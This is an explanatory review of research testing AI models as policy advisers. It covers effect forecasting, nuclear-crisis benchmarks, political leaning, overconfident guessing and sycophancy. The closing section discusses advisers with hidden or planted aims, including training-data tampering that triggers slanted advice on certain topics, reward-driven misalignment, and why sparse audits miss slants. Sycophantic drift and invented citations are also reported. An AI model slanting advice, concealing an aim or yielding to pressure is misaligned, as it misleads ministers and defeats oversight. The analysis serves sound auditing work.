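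Governments often want to know whether a policy that worked elsewhere will work for them. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 10,490 findings from economics and finance papers. Given a policy, an outcome and a description of the setting, the best models correctly predicted about 84% of the time whether the paper reported an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed result. The researchers then gave the models a finding from one study, such as the effect of subsidies on insurance take-up in a Chinese province, and asked about a comparable policy somewhere else. When the two studies had reached different results, the first finding misled the models, and their average accuracy was 44%, about 11.5 percentage points lower than when they had not seen it.

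That average includes some very small models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, got 81% of these hard cases right. Three economists also struggled with a small sample of them, answering 47% correctly, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions.

The models were worst at predicting that a study would find no significant effect, which they did correctly only 19% of the time. An adviser with this weakness would recommend too many programmes that have no effect. The test itself may account for some of these errors, because a small study can miss a real effect. If a policy causes a slight increase that the study fails to detect, a model that predicted the increase is marked wrong.

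In a follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) picked out 1,056 findings on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. The 20 models tested averaged 70% accuracy when the evidence matched the interventionist expectation and 60% when it matched the free-market one. The gap was 20 points in health care but only 1 point in trade. Two of Anthropic's Claude models leaned slightly the other way.

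This may be only partly bias. Among findings that matched one side or the other, 58% supported the interventionist expectation, and the models predicted that side about 60% of the time. A forecaster who favours the more common answer when unsure will do better on the cases where that answer is correct. Even so, a minister considering a market reform in health care has reason to check a model's prediction more carefully than one considering a new public programme.

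### Forecasting trials before the results are out

The tests above all used at least some results that the models could have read. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used only trials whose results first appeared after the models' cutoffs. Researchers had registered the trials publicly, often with a detailed plan for the analysis. Without seeing the results, AI models turned these plans into numerical questions, such as how much an offer would change the share of visitors who buy something. Other runs of the models then forecast the answers without internet access. Vivalt matched the questions to the published papers and kept 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Subjects of the trials included AI tutoring in schools, incentives to take HIV medication and rewards for using less electricity at peak times.

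To compare such different outcomes, Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people vary on the outcome. If pupils' test scores have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result, but a few were far off, which raised the average error to 0.098 SD.

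The table shows the mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, on these papers. Trial results contain random error, so the right-hand column shows the figure after subtracting an estimate of that random error, for the 19 papers where this is possible.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | With trial noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
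| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's error was about half that of always predicting zero, and well under half with the noise removed. Its forecasts were also close to the right size. When Astra forecast an effect 0.10 SD larger, the reported effect was on average about 0.09 SD larger, so Astra showed little of the twofold exaggeration that Ashokkumar's team found in GPT-4.

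Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same trials, so the paper cannot show that Astra beats human advisers. Vivalt did compare Astra with meta-analysis, which combines earlier studies of the same programme. For this comparison, Vivalt took an older collection of studies of development programmes and predicted each from the others. After Vivalt scaled the effects to the size of those in the new trials, these predictions had a mean squared error of 0.035. Astra's error was lower, at 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.116).

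Vivalt took several precautions against leaked results, which would make the models look better than they are. Vivalt excluded a paper if searches of seminar abstracts, slides and news reports found that even one of its findings had been disclosed earlier. The models were also asked whether they recalled any results. They recalled none from the remaining papers but recognised some from the excluded ones, which suggests that asking can detect leaks. Because a model should forecast leaked papers unusually well, Vivalt also removed each model's best-forecast papers one by one, up to half the sample. The models still beat the average of the other papers. Some plans included results from small pilots, but leaving those papers out hardly changed Astra's lead.

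The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the reported result. The result fell within the range 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1, which was overconfident. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a ministry could use the width of the range to decide which policies to test before adopting and which to adopt on the forecast alone.

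The good results come mainly from predicting the outcomes of randomised trials that researchers had described in detail. Of the 39 studies that Vivalt considered before the final checks, 37 were randomised, and the other two concerned bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. The models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A minister's question about a policy is usually much vaguer than a trial plan, although an AI adviser could help to make it more precise.

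### Simulating the people instead of forecasting the effect

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026), published eleven days after Vivalt's paper, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It tested language models on two trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, researchers offered one group of adults about $24 for a first dose. In rural Ghana, villagers watched a video that gave a health message or offered about $3 or $10. Official records showed who got vaccinated.

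The models played the role of each participant, using that person's profile and treatment, and estimated the probability that the person would get vaccinated. The predicted effect was the average estimate for treated people minus the average for untreated people. The researchers first trained four models on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys. Their predictions for the effect of the Swedish payment were 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points, compared with a real effect of 4.7.

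Further training on a pilot sample, a fifth of the trial's own participants, made the models look far better. Most of the vaccination rates they predicted for the remaining participants were then as close to the truth as sampling error allows. In Sweden, models trained only on the pilot estimated the payment's effect at between 1.6 and 2.8 points. But across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, and predicting no effect for any of them would have given an error of 2.3. In Ghana, the models had largely memorised which pilot villages got vaccinated, which was little help in predicting other villages. Batistoni and colleagues also made 72 comparisons between the trained models and ordinary regressions on the same data, and the language model was more accurate in one and less accurate in 26.

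Some of this failure is due to the training data. Only two of the cash incentives in the related studies came with a record of what people did. One raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14, so the models could hardly have learned from these records that money helps.

The models were also much weaker than Vivalt's. The four that the researchers trained have between 7 and 32 billion weights, and the researchers switched off reasoning in those that can reason before answering. The fifth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. It predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment without extra training, but its training data may have included the published paper.

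The two papers also used different methods. Vivalt gave the models a plan for the whole trial and asked them to predict the effect. Batistoni and colleagues asked thousands of separate questions about individuals and subtracted one group's average from the other's, so any error that differed between the groups became part of the estimated effect. Nobody has run both methods on the same new trials with the same current model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the method.

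The papers' results are closer in one respect than they look. If about three-quarters of people get vaccinated, one SD is about 43 percentage points, so Astra's median error of 0.053 SD is about 2.3 points. That is small compared with the wild guesses for Sweden, but it is half the effect of the Swedish payment. The other four Swedish treatments changed vaccination by about 2 points or less, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would have looked accurate on them. A low average error is impressive only if it is lower than that forecaster's, which is true of Astra's across 21 papers but mostly not of the Swedish simulations'.

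### Why lifelike answers prove little

A simulation whose citizens give believable answers may still be wrong about a policy's effect, which could mislead an official who relies on it. Suppose 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 75% with one. A simulation that predicts 72% and 73% is close for both groups but puts the effect at 1 percentage point instead of 5. One that predicts 50% and 55% gets the effect exactly right, though both of its rates are far too low.

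Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how much this matters by having three small, older models answer as each of 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate beliefs and behaviour in 62 countries. The models' errors in predicting people's answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors in predicting the effects of the 11 treatments were more than twice as large as the regressions'. In countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, the estimated effects were only slightly more accurate (the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10).

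Choosing the most realistic simulation can make estimates of a treatment's effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of untreated people, which is all that a researcher can check before a trial. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, and in one of them the error rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt, which took the model through a psychological theory step by step, made the estimates more accurate in 8 of 9 combinations, but comparing answers with those of untreated people would not reliably have picked it.

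The largest errors concerned what people did. Belief in climate change and action on it were only weakly correlated among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation among the simulated ones was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. The models apparently treated anyone convinced of climate change as likely to act on it. A government that tested a public information campaign on simulated citizens could easily conclude that it would change people's behaviour when it would only change their beliefs.

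### Real policies with dated evidence

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* describes PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 laws, regulations and other policies on AI, together with 711 expert analyses. It tests predictions about government policy rather than about treatments that researchers designed for trials. A model receives the text of a policy and evidence dated before the decision, then predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each affected group will gain or lose.

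A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress predicted passage almost as well as a model given the bill's text and earlier events. The rule scored 0.86 and the model 0.89, where the score is the average of the shares of passed and failed bills correctly identified. With the text alone, the model scored 0.80.

In predicting gains and losses, a small model trained on earlier policies scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for always giving the more common answer, and beat much larger models without that training. Simulating each affected party with its own agent lowered the scores for gains and losses by 0.07 to 0.12 compared with asking one model about all the parties together, another sign that simulating participants separately can lose information.

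These scores do not measure whether anyone actually gained or lost. The correct answers came from researched cases, automatic labelling and expert analysts' opinions, which another language model extracted from their writing. Two people who labelled the same 90 cases agreed on 72% of them. A model can therefore do well by predicting what analysts will say about a policy, and if the analysts share a mistake, the model scores higher for repeating it.

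### Policies that no trial can test

National changes to interest rates or the tax code leave no part of the country unaffected for comparison. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) try to provide that comparison with a simulated American economy. They trained simulated households on survey records and fitted the rest of the economy to national statistics. The simulation's one-year forecasts of output and consumption for 2024 were within 0.8% of the real figures, but it predicted sudden changes, such as that of 2020, less accurately. A language model that tested tax policies in the simulation before choosing one achieved 10% higher simulated GDP during an epidemic than a language model that chose without testing.

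A gain of that size from one year's tax policy would be extraordinary in a real country. It may reflect the simulation, or the other model's poor choices, more than the effects of taxes. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of policies that nobody adopted "have no observed ground truth", so they compare their simulation's responses with those of an established economic model, but both the simulation and that model could make the kind of error that Lucas described.

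Irreversible policies raise a different difficulty. Vivalt's sample includes trials of ways to keep pupils engaged in remote lessons in Chicago, and an AI system that forecasts such trials well could help a ministry limit the damage from closing schools. But no trial has closed schools to a random half of a country's pupils for months and then followed their earnings for twenty years, and one begun in March 2020 would have produced results far too late to inform the decision.

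An adviser on unprecedented policies often has to estimate the chance of rare events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested this in a version of the city-building game SimCity. All 24 models overestimated, giving average probabilities between 5% and 30% for events that happened in about 1.5% of replays. If a government faces a 1.5% risk of losing $1 trillion, it is worth spending up to $15 billion to remove the risk, but a forecast of 5% would seem to justify $50 billion, and one of 30% would seem to justify $300 billion. The test exaggerates the problem, because the researchers selected questions whose true probability was low, and any uncertain forecaster will tend to guess too high on those. More capable models also overestimated by less. But the researchers could measure the error only because they could replay each city 1,000 times, which a government can't do with a real policy.

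## Tests of the policy advice that models give

Researchers can use a trial to check a forecast of a policy's effect, but whether the policy was the right one to recommend also depends on values. They therefore have to score policy advice without a set of correct answers.

Testers can compare a model's recommendation with what experts recommended. If a panel of doctors and teachers advised half attendance and the model does too, the match is reassuring. But a model that found a better option would score lower. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose a similar comparison with the public. Citizens chosen by lot would study a case, and governments would favour models that reach similar conclusions for similar reasons. Frazier and Reddie admit that this rewards similarity instead of quality.

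Another method is to ask the same question several times, or reword it, and see whether the advice changes. If a model given the same facts recommends closing schools in one answer and keeping them open in another, at least one answer is poor unless the options are about equally good. But consistent answers don't show that the advice is good, since a model that recommended closing schools whatever the facts would also be consistent.

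Researchers also test whether advice leans towards a party, an ideology or a country. Measuring a lean requires a neutral point, and people disagree about where that is. If the evidence favours one party's policy, a well-informed adviser will appear to lean towards that party.

### Advice on war and peace

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, worked with the company Scale AI on a foreign policy benchmark, or standard set of test questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 scenarios written by specialists. Swapping in different countries turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must choose between accepting the border and sending troops into the disputed area.

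CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* found that when the only choice was whether to use force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 about 45%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had only those two options, but it mostly chose to threaten force when the researchers added that as a third. An official who drafts the options can therefore change a model's advice without changing the facts it is given.

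Three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option cases. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The countries did not all face the same scenarios, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers compared only the scenarios they shared.

Those models date from 2024, and the version in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added only DeepSeek V3, which is also old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

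About half of the scenarios concerned a crisis or war, in which the models could recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons. ERNIE did so least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, because one that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would repeat it five times in a row only 44% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the options between runs, which may explain some of the changes. But on 24% of prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. No government could ignore that difference, so it would at least need to ask many times and see how the answers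 vary. Even then, consistent answers would not necessarily be cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect competent advice, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In a small sample of answers advising China, a quarter cited that policy. A model that fits its advice to each government's doctrine may serve that government well and still make the world more dangerous.

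The team's results changed within three months. Shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, were significantly more likely than others to advise states to acquire them. In the August paper, DeepSeek still threatened nuclear force more often than most models, but it almost never recommended using nuclear force, and no two models differed significantly on whether states should acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers also declined to attribute the differences between models to the developers' nationality. A government that chose its adviser based on the May article would have relied on findings that the same team no longer reported in August.

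A real adviser can also reject every option on the list. When the researchers allowed this in a small follow-up, models rejected the list in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. On arms-control agreements they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. In the main test, GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, which may have been partly because they had to answer yes or no.

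### Reading reports and drafting recommendations

Most government work with AI is more routine and starts with reading. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a study for the research institute RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to sort claims about published policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The categories distinguish, for example, unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones. This test does have an answer key, and the systems got 48% to 54% right.

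Random guessing among six equally common categories would get about 17%, so the systems did much better than chance, but not well enough for an official to rely on them unchecked. An overall percentage also does not show how serious the mistakes were. Accepting a false claim as true is worse than calling an unsupported claim partly inaccurate. The RAND researchers suggest testing newer reasoning models, which may well do better.

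In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) tested the next step, turning findings into recommendations. They collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Three models wrote recommendations from the same evidence. Experts with experience of government policymaking rated 240 of those written by GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 to 3, these averaged about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the human authors' recommendations.

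The experts judged about 60% of GPT-4o's recommendations actionable, meaning that an agency could put them into practice. Edwards and colleagues say the human recommendations are often poor but give no such figure for them, so 60% could be better or worse than current practice. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the figure may not hold for newer ones. Prompts written by experts produced better recommendations than generic prompts did, so some of the skill came from people.

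The three models also graded the recommendations. Edwards and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ gave higher scores to their own work, but the paper's figures only partly support this. When the models wrote from instructions alone, GPT-4o gave its own recommendations an average of 2.35 and Command R+'s 2.32. When the models had also seen an example, GPT-4o gave its own 2.14 and Command R+'s 2.34. Command R+ favoured its own recommendations only in the second case. No automatic score had a correlation above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, which is a bigger problem for using AI to grade AI.

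Lucau and Voicu (2026) also used an AI judge in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* They gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real justification, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

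The models did best on laws that implemented European Union directives, which tend to follow a template. They did worst on politically unusual proposals, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution, and invented plausible reasons for them. Claude Haiku often found the right kind of argument but backed it with wrong dates or made-up article numbers. Such errors are easy to miss because the surrounding argument is competent.

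The judge never scored an answer below 3 and tended to score longer answers higher. The best three models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, so length may explain some of their lead. An official justification also includes only what legislators chose to say in public. If a model had correctly guessed that the religious institution was getting money in return for votes, it would have lost marks.

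Scores based on professional standards avoid this last problem. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on resolving armed conflicts, asked six AI systems for advice on three real situations in Mexico, Sudan and Syria, and scored the answers on ten aspects of good practice. IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) reported an average score of 27 out of 100. Its *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reported an average of 37.1 for newer versions of the systems. ChatGPT scored highest, with 47.0, still below the pass mark of 50, and Gemini fell from first place to fifth.

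IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that adding a few sentences to the prompt improved the weakest areas, so part of the failure lies in how the systems respond by default. A score of 47 is also hard to interpret without knowing how a human mediator would score on the same scale.

### How the choice of model and method changes the reading

Two officials who give the same document to different AI systems may get different accounts of what it is about. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had commercial models analyse 91 AI policies under five headings, including national security, civil rights and economic resilience, then checked the results on 883 more documents.

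One of the policies was a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. When asked simply what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all called it a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as a rule about exports. Over a third of the time, Grok put more than 80% of the weight on a single heading. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to classify a policy as having several aims.

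A summary that finds more aims is not always better, since some laws have one main purpose. But a minister who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out. An update to the same company's model could also change the summary, so Carvão and colleagues want agencies to record which version they used and how they prompted it.

The method matters even when the model stays much the same. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge looked for themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways, which they describe in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026):

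| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read closely | Found assumptions and links that the texts leave implicit | Slow |
| Analysts worked with a customised ChatGPT | 713 labelled passages, grouped into 12 themes | Followed instructions unevenly and needed constant checking |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labelled passages and 57 overlapping themes, later cut to 9 | People had to write the rules for merging themes |
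| A statistical program grouped words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. They differed in depth, speed, cost and how much control people had over the interpretation. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing a method, because the choice depends on which of these qualities a government cares about most. They recommend the second method as a default. Even the script relied on human judgment, since whoever wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into 9 decided which themes would reach a minister. Somebody would still have to make that decision even if a better model produced better labels.

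### Political leaning

In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six AI systems and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Even Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, did so 40% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

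The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed these conditions step by step. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's test | 80% | 43% |
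| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions about style or length | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

Fringe questions were those on which one side's supposed position has little support even among its own voters, such as whether America should conquer territory for its resources. Removing them seems fair. The word limit is somewhat realistic, though, because ministers often want a one-line answer, which leaves out the other side's arguments.

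An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. The LessWrong author had newer AI models check the answers for any preference. Even with the fringe questions excluded, they found a leftward preference in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's, though most were mild. The two judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they were judging, but they usually agreed with each other and with the author's spot checks.

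Models rank differently on other measures. On Anthropic's own test of older models, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%, yet Grok acknowledged opposing views in only 34% of its answers. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer when given the political quizzes in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*. A model can avoid showing a political leaning this way, but it doesn't help someone who needs advice.

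Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and Republicans used to cite it. A model that cites the same evidence now may count as left-leaning in the United States. An American executive order requires federal agencies to choose models that are both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Frazier and Reddie point out that it is unclear how far a model may lean before agencies should stop using it.

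### What the model reads

A model's leaning can also come from the sources it finds. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a newsletter article by a Stanford academic who also advises Meta, describes an experiment during Japan's 2026 snap election. The academic and a co-author, Sho Miyazaki, invented 36,300 voters with different genders, regions and political views, and asked AI models which party each should vote for.

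The models' recommendations depended mainly on voters' policy views, as a voter would hope. Changing a voter's view on one issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 7 at most. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, though it holds only about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Several other parties had broadly similar positions on the issues tested, so matching voters to policies should have spread the recommendations out. The newest models from four companies gave much the same result.

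The likely reason is that the party runs a daily newspaper that anyone can read free online, while Japan's main newspapers increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems. The party's website was among the sources that the models cited most. When asked to classify 30 web addresses, the models recognised the major newspapers every time but often labelled the party's site as independent journalism. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers did not test whether removing the party's newspaper would change the recommendations.

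The problem also occurs outside Japan. University of Copenhagen researchers tested the most popular chatbots with a Danish newspaper's election quiz and found that they all tended to favour certain parties (*Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). A ministry's AI adviser could similarly favour lobbyists' reports because they are free, while many academic journals charge for access. The ministry can pay for the journals and ask who funded each source the adviser cites.

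### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An adviser that does not know something should say so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models do this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that they answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Accuracy has since risen, and Artificial Analysis has recorded 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

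The firm also calculates how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. This rate is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly, out of all those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

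Suppose that two advisers each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One that guesses on 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. One that guesses on 4% gives about 2 wrong answers, or 3% of its answers. A minister could act on the second adviser's answers with far more confidence.

A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis had recorded earlier in 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can score well in this way. Web search also helps with missing facts, if the model recognises that it needs to look. These questions have known answers, so a model that declines to invent the date of a treaty might still state confidently how many infections a school closure would prevent.

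### Sycophancy under pressure

Sycophancy is a particular danger in government because ministers often have a preferred policy before they ask. Suppose a minister wants to keep schools open, and an AI adviser recommends half attendance. The minister objects four times without new evidence. If the adviser then recommends open schools, the minister can cite that advice to critics but has learned nothing about whether the policy is better. A good adviser should change its mind when it learns something, but not just because the minister keeps objecting, so testing for sycophancy takes a whole conversation.

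The company Vetto ran such a test with simulated users who held a range of social and economic views. A panel of four AI models judged the conversations. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. The models most often failed by drifting towards the user's view under sustained pressure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came last in Vetto's list, although it was the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test. Grok 4.3 came first, although 40% of its answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. The two tests measure different things. A model can easily give a balanced first answer when nobody is arguing with it, and that balance may leave more room for a user to push it either way. Vetto's results come from AI judges and have the weaknesses of other AI grading. Still, a government that picked its AI adviser on neutrality alone could end up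 with one that agrees with whichever minister is consulting it.

Better scores on all these tests would not rule out a hidden aim, because a capable system could give sensible answers to test questions while pursuing one.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, strong results in mathematics or forecasting are weak evidence that a model gives good policy advice. One plausible reason for such a gap is that developers can automatically check a proof but not advice on schools.

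The evidence fits this view but doesn't prove it. The best AI systems forecast about as well as leading human forecasters, while none passed IFIT's test of conflict advice. But IFIT's test has no human score for comparison, so these results don't show whether AI falls further short of people in giving advice than in forecasting. Many of the tests of advice also used older models than the latest forecasting contests did. Poor results are not limited to open-ended work, since the systems got about half the questions wrong on RAND's test, which had correct answers. IFIT's average score rose by ten points in a year, which shows that AI's advice is improving, but not whether it is improving more slowly than AI's mathematics.

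Governments would learn more from a blind comparison. Human advisers and AI systems could write advice on the same brief, with the same documents and deadline, and experts with opposing political views could rate the advice without knowing who wrote it. The experts would still disagree about values, but their ratings could at least show whether the AI systems missed options, misread sources or hid trade-offs more often than the human advisers did.

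## Audits of whether a model serves the aims it is given

An AI adviser could beat human experts in a blind comparison and still serve the wrong aims, because slanted advice can be clear, well sourced and correct on most points. Someone may have given the model the wrong aim or tampered with its training data, or the model may have picked up the wrong aim by accident in training.

### How an adviser comes to have the wrong aims

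Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal but not one its models should "pursue autonomously", according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rulebook for model behaviour. Models should instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of whoever builds an application, then those of the user. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only the instructions that seemed good for society, the company would end up judging morality on everyone's behalf.

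An obedient AI adviser serves the public interest only as far as the people who instruct it do. Suppose a ministry hires a contractor to build an adviser on OpenAI's model. The contractor's standing instructions take priority over the minister's questions, and the minister may never see them. OpenAI has promised not to use such instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover what a contractor writes. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the 2025 Spec forbade developers to present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Developers who broke OpenAI's policies could lose access to the model, but only if someone detected the violation.

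Training can also produce an aim that nobody chose. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever ministers adopt its advice. As long as ministers like good policies, a model that recommends the best policy will score well, but so will one that recommends whatever ministers are likely to adopt. The two models behave differently only when ministers dislike the best policy. OpenAI says its models do not fully follow the Spec partly because a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

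*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on a much wider range of subjects. Researchers still disagree about why. A ministry that trained an adviser further on its own files might therefore accidentally change its advice on matters the files never mention. The paper compares models before and after such training, and uses harmless training data as a control. A ministry could run the same comparison before using the new version.

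Tampering is harder to find than an accidental flaw because whoever did it is trying to hide it. An employee, a supplier or a foreign government could add text to the training data that makes a model favour certain interests, perhaps only when a particular subject comes up. The model might give excellent advice on everything else.

### Why slanted advice looks like honest error

Suppose an AI adviser recommends running schools at half attendance and predicts that pupils will lose little. Twenty years later, those pupils earn less than expected. The adviser may have been slanted, mistaken or unlucky, and an auditor cannot tell which from one result. By then the government will also have replaced the model many times. An auditor who wants an answer sooner has to look for signs of a slant in the recommendations themselves.

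Checking a model's recommendations for slant takes a lot of reading. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is slanted, and that a reviewer always recognises a slanted one. The chance that n randomly chosen recommendations are all free of slant is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The reviewer therefore has to read 299 recommendations for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is slanted.

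Real reviewers often miss a slant. If they recognise only half of the slanted recommendations, each check succeeds with a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, and they need about twice as many checks:

| Share of slants the reviewer recognises | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 299 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 95% |
| 50% | 598 | 78% |
| 10% | 2,995 | 26% |

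A reviewer who recognises one slant in ten will probably find nothing in 299 checks, and may wrongly conclude that the adviser is sound. The table's figures also hold only if reviewers miss slants at random. If they always miss one kind, such as the omission of an option they have not thought of, no number of checks will reveal it.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. On average, about 3 of 299 recommendations are slanted and 296 are honest. A reviewer who wrongly suspects 5% of the honest ones will raise about 15 false alarms, so even if the reviewer catches all 3 slanted ones, only one suspicion in six will be correct. Whoever is responsible for the slant can plausibly call each of the 3 an honest mistake.

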